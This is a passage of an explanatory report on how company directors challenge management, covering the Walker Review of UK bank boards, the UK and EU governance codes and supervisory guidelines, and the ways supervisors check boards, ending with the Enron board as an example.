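# Constructive Challenge by Company Directors: The Walker Review and the Oversight of AI Developers

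## What the Walker Review found about challenge on bank boards

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for directing it. The board sets strategy, chooses and sometimes removes the chief executive, and answers to the shareholders. Executive directors also manage the company from day to day. Non-executive directors, whom Americans call outside directors, have no management job at the company and typically give it a few weeks a year. In Britain, both kinds sit on a single board, known as a unitary board, and owe the company the same legal duties. A chairman, normally someone other than the chief executive, leads this board.

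Constructive challenge is one part of a non-executive director's work. It means questioning and testing management's proposals before the board decides, in order to improve or stop them. Britain's governance code for listed companies has included it since 2003, but getting directors to do it has proved difficult. People disagree about why, with some blaming character and group pressure, others a lack of technical knowledge, and others a lack of information and the power to act on it. The question now also arises for the boards of companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the debate took its present form in banking after the financial crisis. In Britain, much of it goes back to the Walker Review.

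### The inquiry and its evidence

In February 2009 Prime Minister Gordon Brown asked Sir David Walker, then a senior adviser to the investment bank Morgan Stanley, to examine the governance of UK banks. The state had by then taken over failed institutions and put public money into others. *The Walker Review of corporate governance*, Barker's assessment for the Institute of Directors, cites the regulator's figure of nearly £1.3 trillion in total support, or 90 per cent of GDP, including guarantees and asset insurance as well as loans and share purchases. Walker published a consultation paper, *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009), on 16 July. After receiving more than 180 written submissions, he published the final report under the same title on 26 November.

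Walker looked at boards because banks in the same country, in the same markets and under the same rules had come out of the crisis in very different condition. He did not deny that regulators had failed too, but he thought only differences in how people ran the banks could fully explain the contrast.

The inference is reasonable but less certain than it sounds. Banks also differed in what they lent against, how they funded themselves and how lucky they were, and a board controls only some of this. Walker was also advised that economists and business schools offered little firm guidance on whether non-executives improve a board's decisions. His evidence was mostly testimony from submissions and from discussions with chairmen, chief executives, other directors, accountants, lawyers and investors. Such testimony is good evidence of how boardrooms work, but weaker evidence of why a particular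 bank failed.

Walker cautioned that it would be unrealistic to expect governance alone to restrain banks if public policy ever again allowed them to take short-term risks with very high borrowing.

### The missing step

The second of the Walker Review's five themes is conduct in the boardroom. Walker concluded that the main deficiencies of bank boards "related much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation". On any major issue, he said, the executives should present a proposal, the board should put it through a disciplined process of challenge and then decide on the policy or strategy, and the executives should then have full power to carry it out.

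In the July paper, Walker wrote that "some" boards had missed the second step, challenge. In November he wrote that the step "appears" to have been missed by "many" boards, which is a broader but slightly less certain claim.

The sequence gives executives and non-executives different jobs, although their legal duties are identical. Executives propose and implement. Non-executives make sure that the company has a capable executive team, take part in the decision, and oversee how the executives carry it out. Walker described an informal contract between the two sides, in which the chief executive accepts questioning before a decision and gets the whole board's support afterwards. But he still wanted directors to re-examine an existing line of business when market conditions had weakened the original case for it. This matters for a bank because a strategy can become more dangerous long after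 the board has approved it.

Walker also considered the two-tier system common in continental Europe, in which a supervisory board sits apart from the managers and can block their plans without the personal friction of challenging a colleague. He decided against it because members of supervisory boards did not seem to get information as good or as prompt as non-executives on a unitary board expect, and they lacked the exchange of views with executives. He also saw no reason to switch in the recent record of Germany, Switzerland and the Benelux countries. He therefore kept the unitary board, where non-executives challenge their own colleagues, and had to look for the remedy largely in how directors behave.

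### Why directors stayed quiet

Walker partly accepted that the crisis happened because bank directors did not understand banking, since some of the failed boards had little relevant experience. But the boards of several of the hardest-hit banks had plenty of financial experience. That experience may even have done some harm, because directors who lacked it may have been too reassured by colleagues who had it. Walker said only that this "may" have happened, and he named no bank in the passage, so readers cannot check the observation against any particular board.

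He also gave reasons why experience might not be enough. The most important task for non-executives is to satisfy themselves that the executive team is capable, and someone can know banking thoroughly and still be a poor judge of people. If the executives are weak, or the bank's systems do not give the board adequate information, the non-executives' expertise cannot make up for those problems until they are fixed.

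In Walker's account, the more important failure was that directors did not challenge the executives on substance and contented themselves with checking that the process was in order. He gave two causes. Some directors were diffident because the subject was so complex that they struggled even to frame a sensible question. They lacked knowledge, though to others in the room they would have seemed to lack nerve. Other directors felt pressure to conform to the group (a short paper on group psychology is annexed to the report). A director who questions a settled policy can look disruptive, uncollegial or even disloyal, and so says nothing. Colleagues take the silence for agreement, and the board ends up with what Walker called an "illusion of unanimity". Each doubter's silence gives the others one more reason to think that nobody else has doubts, which makes them more likely to stay silent too.

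Large boards make challenge harder because a lone questioner is more likely to be isolated. Deloitte, the accountancy firm, found for the review that the median board of a UK-listed bank had 16 members in 2007/08, compared with an average of 10 across the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. The people Walker consulted tended to favour 10 to 12. He made no recommendation on size, because a global bank may have good reasons to put the heads of its main businesses on the board.

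Walker thought that having more executives on a board increased the danger of "executive groupthink", in which a group drifts into agreement without critically testing the alternatives. But if the chief executive is the only executive on the board, or nearly the only one, that person can control what the other directors hear. Non-executives who know the industry can also settle into a comfortable consensus with the managers, which was one of Walker's reasons for wanting some directors from outside finance.

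Walker also observed that people seldom become chief executive without a toughness that does not always tolerate challenge. Long tenure and past success raise the risk of arrogance, making challenge more necessary and probably more difficult. This suggests that boards will tend to be least likely to question a chief executive when challenge is most needed.

### Too little challenge and too much

Directors can also challenge too much. Walker described a spectrum from relatively unquestioning support for the executives to "persistent and ultimately unconstructive challenge". A board should be neither unduly acquiescent nor unduly intrusive. He judged that several important boards had been much too acquiescent before the crisis.

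He did not say where the right point lies, but on his account non-executives need to supply more challenge the more entrenched the chief executive is and the less challenge that person meets from other executives. He offered one practical test, which was that executives should expect to be challenged and should come away from the debate feeling that they got something out of it. This is a useful guide to tone but a doubtful measure of whether challenge has worked, because a chief executive may not feel any benefit when the board has just turned down a favourite acquisition.

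Walker's worry that challenge could become obstructive shaped his proposals. He rejected a suggestion that banks appoint one or more full-time non-executives, partly because a permanent overseer might impede the executives in carrying out agreed strategy. He wanted non-executives to meet more often without the executives, to share their thinking and develop alternatives, but added that the whole board must still be able to work together and endorse a strategy. Some of the questioning could move to committees, where a smaller and less formal setting makes it easier to speak frankly.

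However, Walker said in July that somewhat less collegial boards would be "a small price to pay for better governance", according to The Global Treasurer's *UK FS Industry Responds Positively to Walker Review*. The senior independent director, a non-executive who acts as a sounding board for the chairman and a go-between for the other directors, was to be what he called the "potentially negative charge" on the board. He thought a board would probably need to replace a chief executive who had become effectively unchallengeable.

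### A duty the code already contained

These demands were not new. Companies on the main London market had to report against the Combined Code, a set of principles and provisions that the Financial Reporting Council, the body responsible for UK corporate governance standards, published and revised. Under the Code's "comply or explain" approach, a company follows each provision or tells its shareholders why it has not. The Financial Reporting Council's *The Combined Code on Corporate Governance* (2008), published as the crisis was deepening, states under its first principle that non-executives "should constructively challenge and help develop proposals on strategy". The same sentence appears in the Financial Reporting Council's *The Combined Code on Corporate Governance* (2003), which applied to reporting years from November 2003, so bank directors had worked under it for several years by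 the time the banks got into trouble.

The wording comes from *Review of the role and effectiveness of non-executive directors* (Higgs, 2003), a report to the Treasury and the trade department after a run of corporate failures and a steep fall in share prices. Derek Higgs noticed that the code at the time gave no guidance on the role of non-executives, and proposed a description under four headings: strategy, performance, risk and people. Under strategy, he wrote that they should "constructively challenge and contribute to the development of strategy". The Council kept "constructively challenge" and reworded the rest.

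The word "constructively" reflected a tension that earlier inquiries had seen between monitoring executives and helping them with strategy. Higgs commissioned 40 in-depth interviews with directors, and the researchers concluded that the two roles are in tension but compatible. Non-executives who only monitor come to be seen as "an alien policing influence", while those who only help with strategy become too close to management. The researchers also described a cycle in which executives who find the non-executives' questions valuable become more open, and that openness leads to better questions. Ill-informed interventions break the cycle because executives become defensive and try to reduce the non-executives' role, which makes the non-executives suspicious. The researchers described much the same spectrum that Walker drew six years later, but they also explained how badly judged challenge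 deprives a director of the information needed to challenge well.

The boards that failed already had the right instruction on challenge, but it did not work. The way companies reported against the Code helps to explain why nobody noticed. The sentence on challenge was a supporting principle, not a numbered provision. A company that applied a main principle by complying with the associated provisions could simply report that it had done so. The provisions covered matters such as the number of meetings, attendance, and having different people as chairman and chief executive. A board could therefore report full compliance in good faith without disclosing whether any director had ever challenged anything. One provision asked directors to have unresolved concerns recorded in the minutes, but board minutes are not public. In June 2008 the Financial Reporting Council described its 2007 review of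 the Code as "generally reassuring" about the Code's content and impact.

Walker thought the Code's definition of the role was still broadly apt. He argued that boardroom behaviour depends partly on "accepted conventions", and that these had to change so that directors were plainly expected to test what they heard. He doubted that legislation could achieve this and thought it might encourage box-ticking. He therefore turned to who should sit on the board and what to ask of them.

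### Formal independence and independence of mind

Governance codes had mostly answered the question of who should sit on a board with formal independence, meaning the absence of certain listed ties to the company. Under the Combined Code a board had to give reasons if it called a non-executive independent despite any of the following:

- employment by the company within the last five years
- a material business relationship with it within the last three
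- pay from it beyond a director's fee, or a place in its share option, performance pay or pension scheme
- close family ties with its directors, advisers or senior staff
- cross-directorships or other significant links with fellow directors
- a role as representative of a significant shareholder
- more than nine years on the board

At larger companies, at least half the board, leaving out the chairman, had to be independent.

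Independence of mind is the capacity to form one's own judgement and voice it under pressure, whatever one's ties. Higgs had distinguished it from formal independence. Every director, executives included, should be "independent of mind and willing and able to challenge, question and speak up". Some should also pass the formal test, because managers' interests can conflict with shareholders' on matters such as executive pay and the audit, and a general legal duty to act for the company did not give enough assurance.

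Walker thought banks had given up too much experience for the sake of formal independence. His main example was retired bank executives. The five-year rule discouraged them from joining the board of their own bank, and they were understandably reluctant to join the board of a recent rival, so the industry lost much of what they knew. He also thought boards should be able to keep a valuable non-executive beyond nine years. He did not insist on amending the Code, since a board could depart from it and explain why. Some shareholders had turned "comply or explain" into "comply or else", and he asked shareholders to be more patient with such explanations than many had been.

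Walker added that bank boards on which the former chief executive had become chairman seemed to have done relatively well, both over the longer run and in the crisis. Yet the Code advised against that move, and Higgs had found that such chairmen struggle to make room for a successor and take their inside knowledge for granted. Walker gave no figures or names, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his observation.

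Walker wanted directors to have expertise as well as character. He wrote that a combination of financial industry experience and independence of mind is "much more relevant" than a combination of lesser experience and formal independence. He was willing to give up the formal test of independence to get more experience and more independence of mind, which both matter for challenge. He expected a majority of a bank's non-executives to have relevant financial experience, because a bank's failure can harm society at large and its risks can change very quickly. He never said whether, if he had to choose, he would prefer a knowledgeable director who kept quiet or a bold one who did not understand the business.

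Outsiders find the independence of mind that Walker preferred much harder to verify than formal independence. Anyone can look up when a director left the company's payroll, but mainly the other directors can judge whether that person will speak against a popular chief executive, and a board that has grown too comfortable may not judge it well. The formal test is crude, and a board could call a director independent despite a listed tie. But the Code then expected the board to state its reasons, which shareholders could question.

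### What Walker recommended

Four of the 39 recommendations bear most directly on challenge.

Recommendation 6 restates the duty by saying that non-executives should be "ready, able and encouraged to challenge and test proposals on strategy" from the executives. They should also satisfy themselves that decisions about risk rest on accurate and full enough information, with outside analysis where they think it necessary. The recommendation replaces "help develop" in the Code's sentence with "test", which tilts the role towards scrutiny. "Ready" concerns a director's disposition, "able" concerns knowledge and skill, and "encouraged" depends on other people, above all the chairman. Walker wanted the duty written into each director's letter of appointment. He also wanted it used as guidance by the Financial Services Authority, then the bank regulator, which had to approve bank directors. A director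 who lacked the strength of character to take part in challenge would put their own place on the board in question.

Recommendation 3 concerns how much time non-executives give to the role. At major UK banks and similar institutions, they typically gave around 25 days a year, leaving aside the two crisis years. The July paper set a minimum of 30 to 36 days for those on a major bank's board. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth, objected that each director and ultimately the chairman should decide the time needed. The Institute of Chartered Secretaries and Administrators warned that companies would become less willing to let their own executives serve on other boards. Walker softened the final version. The non-executives as a group must give more time than before, but the 30 to 36 days apply to "several" of them, which allows a director from overseas or a serving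 chief executive to give less.

The other two recommendations concern the chairman, whose role Walker called paramount. Under Recommendation 9, the chairman sets an agenda that leaves enough time for substantive discussion of strategy, sees that directors receive accurate and timely information, and must "facilitate, encourage and expect" critical contributions from them. Recommendation 8 calls for a chairman with both financial industry experience and a record of leading a board well. If no candidate has enough of both, the board should give particular weight to leadership, provided other directors know the industry. Walker reasoned that a capable chairman can learn about banking fairly quickly through intensive training, but that a bank should not have a chairman who is "learning leadership on the job". This is the closest Walker came to putting a personal quality above knowledge, although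 leading a board so that others speak is a different skill from speaking up oneself.

### The complaint about training and evaluation

The main proposals were well received. Lord Myners, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, said board members must in future ask their chief executives tougher questions. The Global Treasurer's *FRC Issues Update on Combined Code Review* reports that Sir Christopher Hogg, who chaired the Financial Reporting Council, named proper challenge in the boardroom as one of two main themes to emerge from the Council's own review of the Code.

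The Institute of Directors liked most of the July proposals, including the decision to rely on the Code rather than statute. But Barker, its head of corporate governance, thought the proposals on training and evaluation were not bold enough, which was disappointing in a review that had blamed behaviour. In Barker's view, Walker was detailed about pay and risk management but "curiously unwilling to be prescriptive" about how directors learn to do their work. Walker had asked for tailored induction and training for each non-executive, but had not considered making directorship more like a profession, with continuing education and a shared ethical framework. He also wanted boards to evaluate their own performance formally, with an outsider's help every second or third year, and to publish a statement about the evaluation. Barker pointed out that the assessor did not have to follow a recognised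 standard, as a financial auditor must.

The institute had an interest in making this criticism, because Barker's main example of a missed opportunity was the Chartered Director qualification, which the institute awards. Barker also conceded that the qualification does little to teach directors about a particular industry. The criticism still has force, because if the fault lay in how directors behaved in board meetings, training and evaluation were the two proposals that addressed it most directly, and Walker left most of the detail of both to the boards.

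The November report partly addressed the complaint. Walker extended the training to executives, to cover parts of the business outside their own. The evaluation statement now had to describe how the board identifies the skills it needs to challenge key risks and decisions, and to indicate how far it had dealt with the problems the evaluation raised. He also stressed that directors must be able to criticise the chairman, the chief executive and one another anonymously, since loyalty and a wish to avoid conflict would otherwise make them less candid. He encouraged the firms that carry out evaluations to form a professional group and agree standards, but did not make this a recommendation. Stronger proposals during the consultation were to have the outside evaluator attest that the published statement matched the findings, and to give shareholders an advisory vote on the statement. Walker thought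 the new statement was a big enough step for the time being and left both proposals for individual boards to decide.

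## How codes and supervisors define challenge and check for it

Walker did not settle how people outside the boardroom would know whether directors had started to challenge. Since 2010, code writers and bank supervisors have reworded the duty to challenge more than once. They have also tried four main ways of checking whether directors fulfil it: vetting them before appointment, reading board minutes, reviewing the board's performance and sitting in on meetings.

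### The UK Code since 2010

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) revised the Combined Code in 2010 and renamed it the UK Corporate Governance Code. It kept the sentence about challenging and helping to develop proposals on strategy, without adopting Walker's suggested word "test". But it promoted the sentence from a supporting principle to a main principle, and listed companies had to tell shareholders how they applied the main principles. The 2010 Code also called for an outsider to help evaluate the boards of the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London market, at least every three years.

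In 2018 the FRC shortened the Code, dropped the distinction between main and supporting principles, and gave the duty its present wording. It kept that wording in the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), a limited revision mainly concerned with internal controls. Under Principle H, non-executives should have enough time for the role and should "provide constructive challenge, strategic guidance, offer specialist advice and hold management to account".

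The old sentence tied challenge to proposals on strategy. Principle H does not limit what directors should challenge, so the duty now clearly covers risk, performance and conduct as well. It also separates challenge from advice, which the old wording combined. However, it does not define good challenge, so a director who rarely questions management could still claim to have provided challenge.

Other parts of the Code give the duty some support. Principle F makes the chair responsible for promoting "a culture of openness and debate", helping all the non-executives to contribute, and getting them accurate, timely and clear information. Principle G calls for a mix of directors in which no individual or small group dominates decisions. Under Provision 13, the non-executives have a prime role in appointing and removing executive directors, and the chair should hold meetings with them without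 executives present.

Under Provision 8, if directors have concerns about how the board operates or how managers run the company, and these "cannot be resolved", the minutes should record them. A non-executive who resigns with such concerns should put them in a written statement to the chair, who circulates it to the board, and both the minutes and the statement stay inside the company.

"Comply or explain" applies only to the provisions. A company that departs from one should give the background and a clear rationale, describe the effect, and, if the departure is temporary, say when it expects to conform. The FRC asks investors not to judge these explanations mechanically. A company has to apply the principles, however, and report on this in a way that lets shareholders evaluate how it has done so.

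A company therefore cannot explain why it has not applied Principle H instead of applying it, as it could with a provision. But shareholders have little evidence for evaluating its account of how it applied the principle, because a passive board can still comply with every provision that bears on challenge, as it could under the Combined Code. Auditors also check little of what the company reports about challenge. The UK listing rules require them to review what it reports on the provisions about whistleblowing, audit, risk and internal control, but not what it reports on unresolved concerns, private meetings or the board's review of its own performance.

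### What the guidance adds

The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) gives more detailed advice. The FRC updates it several times a year, most recently on 2 December 2026, with minor clarifications that did not change the advice on challenge. The guidance is voluntary, and the FRC warns boards not to use it as a checklist.

The chair has the largest role in constructive challenge. The chair should make sure that the board "applies sufficient and constructive challenge to major proposals", that nobody cuts debate short, and that the board seeks outside expertise when a problem warrants it. The chair should also challenge the chief executive while respecting their responsibility for running the company. Executive directors should welcome challenge as a way of drawing on outside experience.

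Before a final decision, the chief executive should explain to the board "in a balanced way any divergence of view" among senior managers. A non-executive who learns that the finance director and the head of sales disagree about an acquisition knows where to start asking questions. The weakness is that the chief executive must often report disagreement that threatens their own proposal.

The FRC also lists 15 risk factors for poor decisions. They include:

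- a dominant person or group that inhibits others
- too little diversity of perspective, which can lead to groupthink
- too little knowledge and ability to test underlying assumptions
- a failure to act on concerns that someone has raised
- managers who bring matters to the board for sign-off rather than debate
- an inability to challenge effectively
- inadequate information, poor papers and too little time

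The list includes the three usual explanations for weak oversight: behaviour, knowledge, and information and power. The FRC does not rank them or say how they interact, so a board could recognise several of these signs in itself and still not know which to fix first.

For significant decisions, the FRC suggests extra steps. The board papers can describe how managers developed and challenged a proposal before it reached the board, so that directors can assess that process before the project itself. The board can also commission an independent report, consult an expert, set up a special committee, hold more meetings or appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. The minutes should record the issues directors raised and the reasons for the decision. Afterwards, the board may want to review both the decision and how it was made.

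The guidance also recommends involving executives early, so that directors can share concerns "well before the point of decision". This is sensible, because managers who have spent six months on a plan will find it hard to give up. But it means some of the most useful challenge happens before the formal meeting, when outsiders are less likely to see it.

### The European definition of independence of mind

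European bank regulators have gone further than the FRC in describing the kind of director who offers challenge. They also have more power, because the supervisors they write for can stop someone from joining a bank's board or remove a sitting director.

Two EU bodies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), have written joint guidelines on who is suitable to direct a bank or investment firm. The guidelines apply to both unitary and two-tier boards. The version in force dates from July 2021, and ESMA and EBA (2026) published a draft revision for consultation in February 2026. Like Walker, the two bodies trace the need for such rules to weak challenge before the financial crisis.

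The draft treats independence of mind as "a pattern of behaviour" that shows above all when the board debates and decides. Every member of the board needs it, executives included. The bank has to assess two things, of which the first is whether the person has the necessary behavioural skills. These include:

- the ability to present their views, discuss strategy and business objectives, assess and challenge colleagues' proposed decisions critically and independently, and act in an independent manner
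- the ability to ask questions of the executives
- the ability to resist groupthink

The second is whether the person has conflicts of interest serious enough to stop them from doing the job independently and objectively. The bank should consider at least:

- economic interests, such as shareholdings or a loan from the bank to the director's own company
- personal or professional relationships with the bank's major owners
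- personal or professional relationships with staff of the bank or its group
- other jobs, including recent past ones
- relationships with outside parties such as important suppliers and consultancies
- membership or ownership of an organisation with conflicting interests
- political influence or political relationships
- a move from an executive post to the chair or a non-executive seat at the same bank within three years

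A conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify a director. The board should discuss, document and manage the conflict, and the director should abstain from voting on the matter. The bank should also tell its supervisor about any conflict that may affect independence of mind. Owning shares in the bank or having an account or loan there does not by itself put a director's independence of mind in doubt.

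Formal independence is a separate status that only some non-executives need. ESMA and EBA list situations in which they presume that a director is not independent, much as the UK Code does. Long service counts against a director after 12 years in the European draft and after nine in the UK. The UK Code asks for half the board to be independent, while the draft asks large or listed banks for a "sufficient number" of independent members and most others for at least one. A European bank that wants to treat a director as independent despite one of the listed situations must justify this to its supervisor, whereas a UK company explains itself to shareholders.

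ESMA and EBA state that an independent member is not necessarily independent of mind, because the person "might lack the required behavioural skills". Higgs and Walker drew the same distinction, but ESMA and EBA make it part of a test that a director can fail.

### From courage to ability

The 2026 draft changes the first of the behavioural skills. Under the 2021 guidelines, a director needs "courage, conviction and strength" to assess and challenge colleagues' proposals effectively. The draft replaces these qualities with the ability to present views, discuss, assess and challenge. The other two skills, questioning executives and resisting groupthink, are essentially unchanged.

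The new wording is easier to apply, because a bank can look for evidence that a candidate analyses proposals critically, but nobody has a good measure of courage. However, it leaves out the willingness to challenge, and plenty of people who are able to challenge a chief executive choose not to. The requirement that independence of mind show itself as a pattern of behaviour covers part of this gap, since an able director who never speaks up does not meet it.

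Under the draft, the board also has to understand the bank's computer systems, its uses of AI and the risks of both, and the bank should train its directors accordingly.

The banks' main objections were to other changes. The European Banking Federation's *EBF comments to the ESMA/EBA draft joint GLs* (2026) supports high standards of integrity, competence and independence of mind, but calls the draft too prescriptive. The federation argues that detailed criteria would turn a judgement about people into a compliance checklist, and that the draft reflects "a certain degree of mistrust" towards boards and their nomination committees. It also thinks that ESMA and the EBA had two-tier boards in mind and did not allow enough for countries where executives and non-executives sit on the same board. It asks what would happen in practice without the guidelines, given that EU directives and national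 company law already contain the core duties.

The federation represents the companies that would have to do the paperwork. Still, the history of the Combined Code supports its worry about checklists.

The sharpest dispute is over former executives. The draft treats a quick move from chief executive to chair as a possible conflict of interest that could affect independence of mind, and recommends a cooling-off period where possible. The European Banking Federation replies that a past executive job may well stop someone from counting as formally independent, but does not impair their ability to think independently. It says the former executive's interests are "fully aligned" with the bank's. It also argues that company law already deals with conflicts by having directors withdraw from discussions, and that a three-year wait goes beyond what the directive allows the EBA to require.

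The federation is right that the two kinds of independence are different, but its argument about interests does not address the concern that a new chair may struggle to oversee decisions he or she made as chief executive. Someone who wants the best for the bank can still be slow to see that their own earlier strategy was a mistake. Withdrawing from discussions would not help much, because so much of the board's work in the chair's first years concerns those decisions. Walker's impression that such chairmen had done relatively well at banks is some evidence for the federation's view, though he gave no figures.

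The consultation closed on 25 May 2026, and the EBA still listed the existing guidelines as in force that summer. RegAlert's *Governance regulation in European Union*, an online list of new rules, includes a final EBA report, dated 5 November 2026, on the separate internal governance guidelines, but no final version of the suitability guidelines. The wording about courage therefore still appears to be in force.

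The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) that covered the composition, functioning and effectiveness of bank boards. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report "focused exclusively on good practices", planned for the first quarter of 2027. The decision resulted from a review of about 130 supervisory publications, of which the ECB discontinued around 40. None of these publications was legally binding, so banks' formal obligations do not change. But a supervisor can more easily ask a bank why it falls short of an expectation than why it does not follow others' good practice.

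### Credible challenge in the United States

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, uses the phrase "credible challenge" in its handbooks for the way directors hold management accountable. Directors stay engaged, ask questions and draw out the facts they need until they are satisfied that management's strategies are viable and in the bank's interests. Under this definition, a director must not only ask questions but also get answers good enough to rely on.

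The OCC adopted heightened standards in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these standards, directors should be able to question, challenge and, when necessary, oppose management if a proposal would take the bank beyond the amount of risk it has agreed to run or would threaten its safety. Directors may rely on reports from the bank's risk managers and internal auditors. Principle H of the UK Code has no equivalent of "oppose", though holding management to account presumably includes saying no.

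The Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding companies that own banks, issued guidance on board effectiveness in February 2021. It applies to large domestic holding companies, generally those with $100 billion or more in assets. In the Fed's description, an effective board:

- sets a clear and consistent direction on strategy and risk
- directs senior managers to supply the information it needs
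- oversees those managers and holds them accountable
- supports the independence and standing of risk management and internal audit
- keeps its own membership and structure fit for the job

The Fed issued the guidance after a review in which it concluded that boards were spending too much time on supervisors' detailed demands and too little on their core work. Two of the five points concern directors' information. The Fed expects a board to tell managers what information it wants, and to protect the people inside the bank whose job is to report bad news. The UK guidance makes the chair and the chief executive mainly responsible for getting good information to the board.

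Both regulators have since moved to narrow what examiners look at. In operating principles published in November 2025, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to processes and documentation that pose no such risk. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would leave a handful of the largest banks subject to them. Under the Fed's principles, an examiner who finds thin minutes and a quiet board has less reason to pursue the matter unless it threatens the bank's finances, where weak challenge seldom shows up until late.

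### Checking before appointment

The first check can take place before a director starts. In Europe the bank assesses the candidate first, and the supervisor then verifies that assessment, sometimes after an interview. Where supervisors normally assess directors only after they start, ESMA and EBA want large banks to submit an application at least 30 working days before a new executive or chair takes up the post, so that the supervisor can raise any doubts in time.

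For behavioural skills, the draft tells banks to consider a person's past and ongoing behaviour, "in particular within the institution". Such behaviour is good evidence about a director who is up for another term. A newcomer has no record at the bank, and their previous boards are unlikely to share minutes, so the assessors have to rely on references, reputation and the interview.

A supervisor can find out in an interview whether a candidate understands how the bank makes money and can reason about its risks. It is much harder to find out whether the candidate will interrupt a successful chief executive in front of colleagues, because candidates know which answer the supervisor wants and are unlikely to admit that they dislike conflict. Whether any selection test predicts this conduct is a question for research on speaking up.

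Assessing knowledge poses a similar but milder problem. ESMA and EBA say that years in a job or a particular degree cannot settle whether someone knows enough, and that banks must judge case by case. They also expect a new assessment when something happens that could affect a director's suitability, including independence of mind. This partly makes up for the weakness of the first check, if someone notices and reports the change.

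### Reading the minutes

Supervisors, unlike shareholders, can demand board minutes, which are the easiest evidence of challenge to collect. A supervisor who reads two years of minutes can see whether directors ever sent a proposal back, asked for more analysis or returned to a problem that managers had promised to fix.

The UK Code produces less evidence of challenge than it seems to, because Provision 8 calls for a record only of concerns that the board cannot resolve. It requires no record when a director objects and the chief executive changes the plan, or when the director loses heart and drops the matter. The FRC's advice to note the issues raised and the reasons for a significant decision would capture more, but it is optional.

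Minutes are also a summary, which the company secretary writes and the board approves. The secretary decides whether to record ten minutes of argument as a paragraph or as the single word "discussed", and lawyers may prefer the shorter version in case of a lawsuit. Conversations before the meeting do not appear. A board that follows the FRC's advice and deals with its doubts early may therefore have minutes that show less challenge than those of a worse board that argues for show.

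Once directors know that supervisors read minutes for signs of challenge, they have a reason to produce those signs. A director can ask a question for the record, accept any answer, and have proof of diligence if things go wrong. Board secretaries can write that the board "challenged" management on an item when somebody only asked about it. Counting questions would reward this behaviour. The follow-up to a question is harder to fake, so a careful reader would look for a changed proposal, a deadline for a better answer, or a director who raised the matter again at the next meeting.

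### Board performance reviews

The UK relies most heavily on the board performance review. Under Provision 21, the board, its committees, the chair and each director should undergo a formal and rigorous review every year. The chair should also commission regular reviews with outside help, at least every three years in the FTSE 350. The 2018 Code asked chairs only to consider using an outsider. The annual report should name the reviewer and disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors. It should also describe how much contact the reviewer had with the board, the outcome of the review and the board's response.

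Board reviews vary widely. The FRC warns that those based on questionnaires are "unlikely to get underneath the dynamics in the boardroom". It recommends that reviewers read board and committee papers, meet directors individually, talk to executives and watch the board at work. They can examine how the chair secures enough debate on contentious decisions, how well the board discusses individual proposals, and how the non-executives get on with the executives. Directors can also assess one another.

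This answers part of Barker's complaint that evaluators did not have to follow a recognised standard. The FRC now refers companies to two registers of accredited reviewers, though it only suggests that companies consider using them. The Code's provisions on reviews omit the two stronger ideas from Walker's consultation, which were to require reviewers to confirm that the published summary matches their findings and to give shareholders a vote on it.

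The chair selects the reviewer, agrees the scope and is responsible for acting on the results, even though the review often needs to examine how the chair runs meetings. The senior independent director can lead the part of the review that concerns the chair, or all of it if necessary, which helps if that director is willing to be unpopular. The reviewer also has a commercial reason to be tactful, since a company that dislikes the report can hire someone else for the next review three years later.

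A reviewer who specialises in how boards work can tell whether directors listen to each other and argue openly, but even an excellent one may not know the business well enough to tell whether they are arguing about the right risk. A bank's board could hold a lively debate about branch closures while nobody asks how the bank would fund itself if lenders lost confidence in it, and the reviewer could reasonably give the board good marks.

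### Watching the board

A few supervisors observe boards directly. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, has supervised behaviour and culture at financial companies since 2011, and employs organisational psychologists to do this. They read documents, survey staff, interview directors and executives, and sit in on board meetings. They look at how the group makes decisions, how its leader behaves, how people communicate and what happens when somebody disagrees, and then discuss what they saw with the board.

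These methods are more useful together than any one is alone. If every director says in an interview that debate is open, but observers see the same two people do all the talking, the supervisor has a specific discrepancy to raise. Observers can also see things that minutes leave out, such as a chair who sums up before the directors with doubts have spoken, or a chief executive who gives a long reply that doesn't answer the question.

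Australia tried something similar after a public inquiry into misconduct by its banks. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, examined how the boards of seven large financial companies oversaw risks such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. It reviewed documents, held interviews, and hired a consultancy, Kiel Advisory Group, to study directors' mindsets and behaviour. ASIC reported in 2019 that managers had too often exceeded the limits their boards had approved for these risks, and that important information was often buried in long, dense board papers. These findings are as much about how boards used their information and authority as about whether individual directors were willing to speak.

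Observing board meetings has its own limits. Directors who know a supervisor is present may ask more questions than usual or save awkward ones for later. An observer sees only one or two of perhaps ten meetings a year and hears none of the telephone calls in between. Most supervisors do not employ the specialists this work needs, so it can cover only a few boards at a time. A psychologist who notices that nobody challenged a proposal also needs a banker's help to judge whether someone should have.

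## The case for putting behaviour first

A supervisor who sends psychologists into a boardroom assumes that how well directors oversee managers depends largely on how they behave. Some people who study and advise boards go further and think behaviour matters more than knowledge of the industry, so a company should choose directors for their behaviour and fill gaps in their expertise afterwards.

### Why knowledge might come second

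The argument usually begins with boards that failed despite their directors' knowledge. A common example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid an accounting scandal. *What Makes Great Boards Great* (Sonnenfeld, 2002) notes that Enron's directors included an accounting professor, former chief executives of an insurer and an international bank, a hedge fund manager, and an economist who had run the federal commodity futures regulator. Sonnenfeld, who studies boards at Yale, thought no company could have had more suitable financial experience. Yet board members said Enron's transactions had confused them.

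On the behavioural view, these directors failed by approving deals they knew they did not understand, when they could have withheld approval until someone explained. Their confusion did not necessarily mean they lacked knowledge of accounting, since someone can know accounting well without understanding a particular set of deals. Courage would not have solved everything, though, because Enron's chairman and chief executive never told the board that an employee, Sherron Watkins, had raised major questions about the company's finances.

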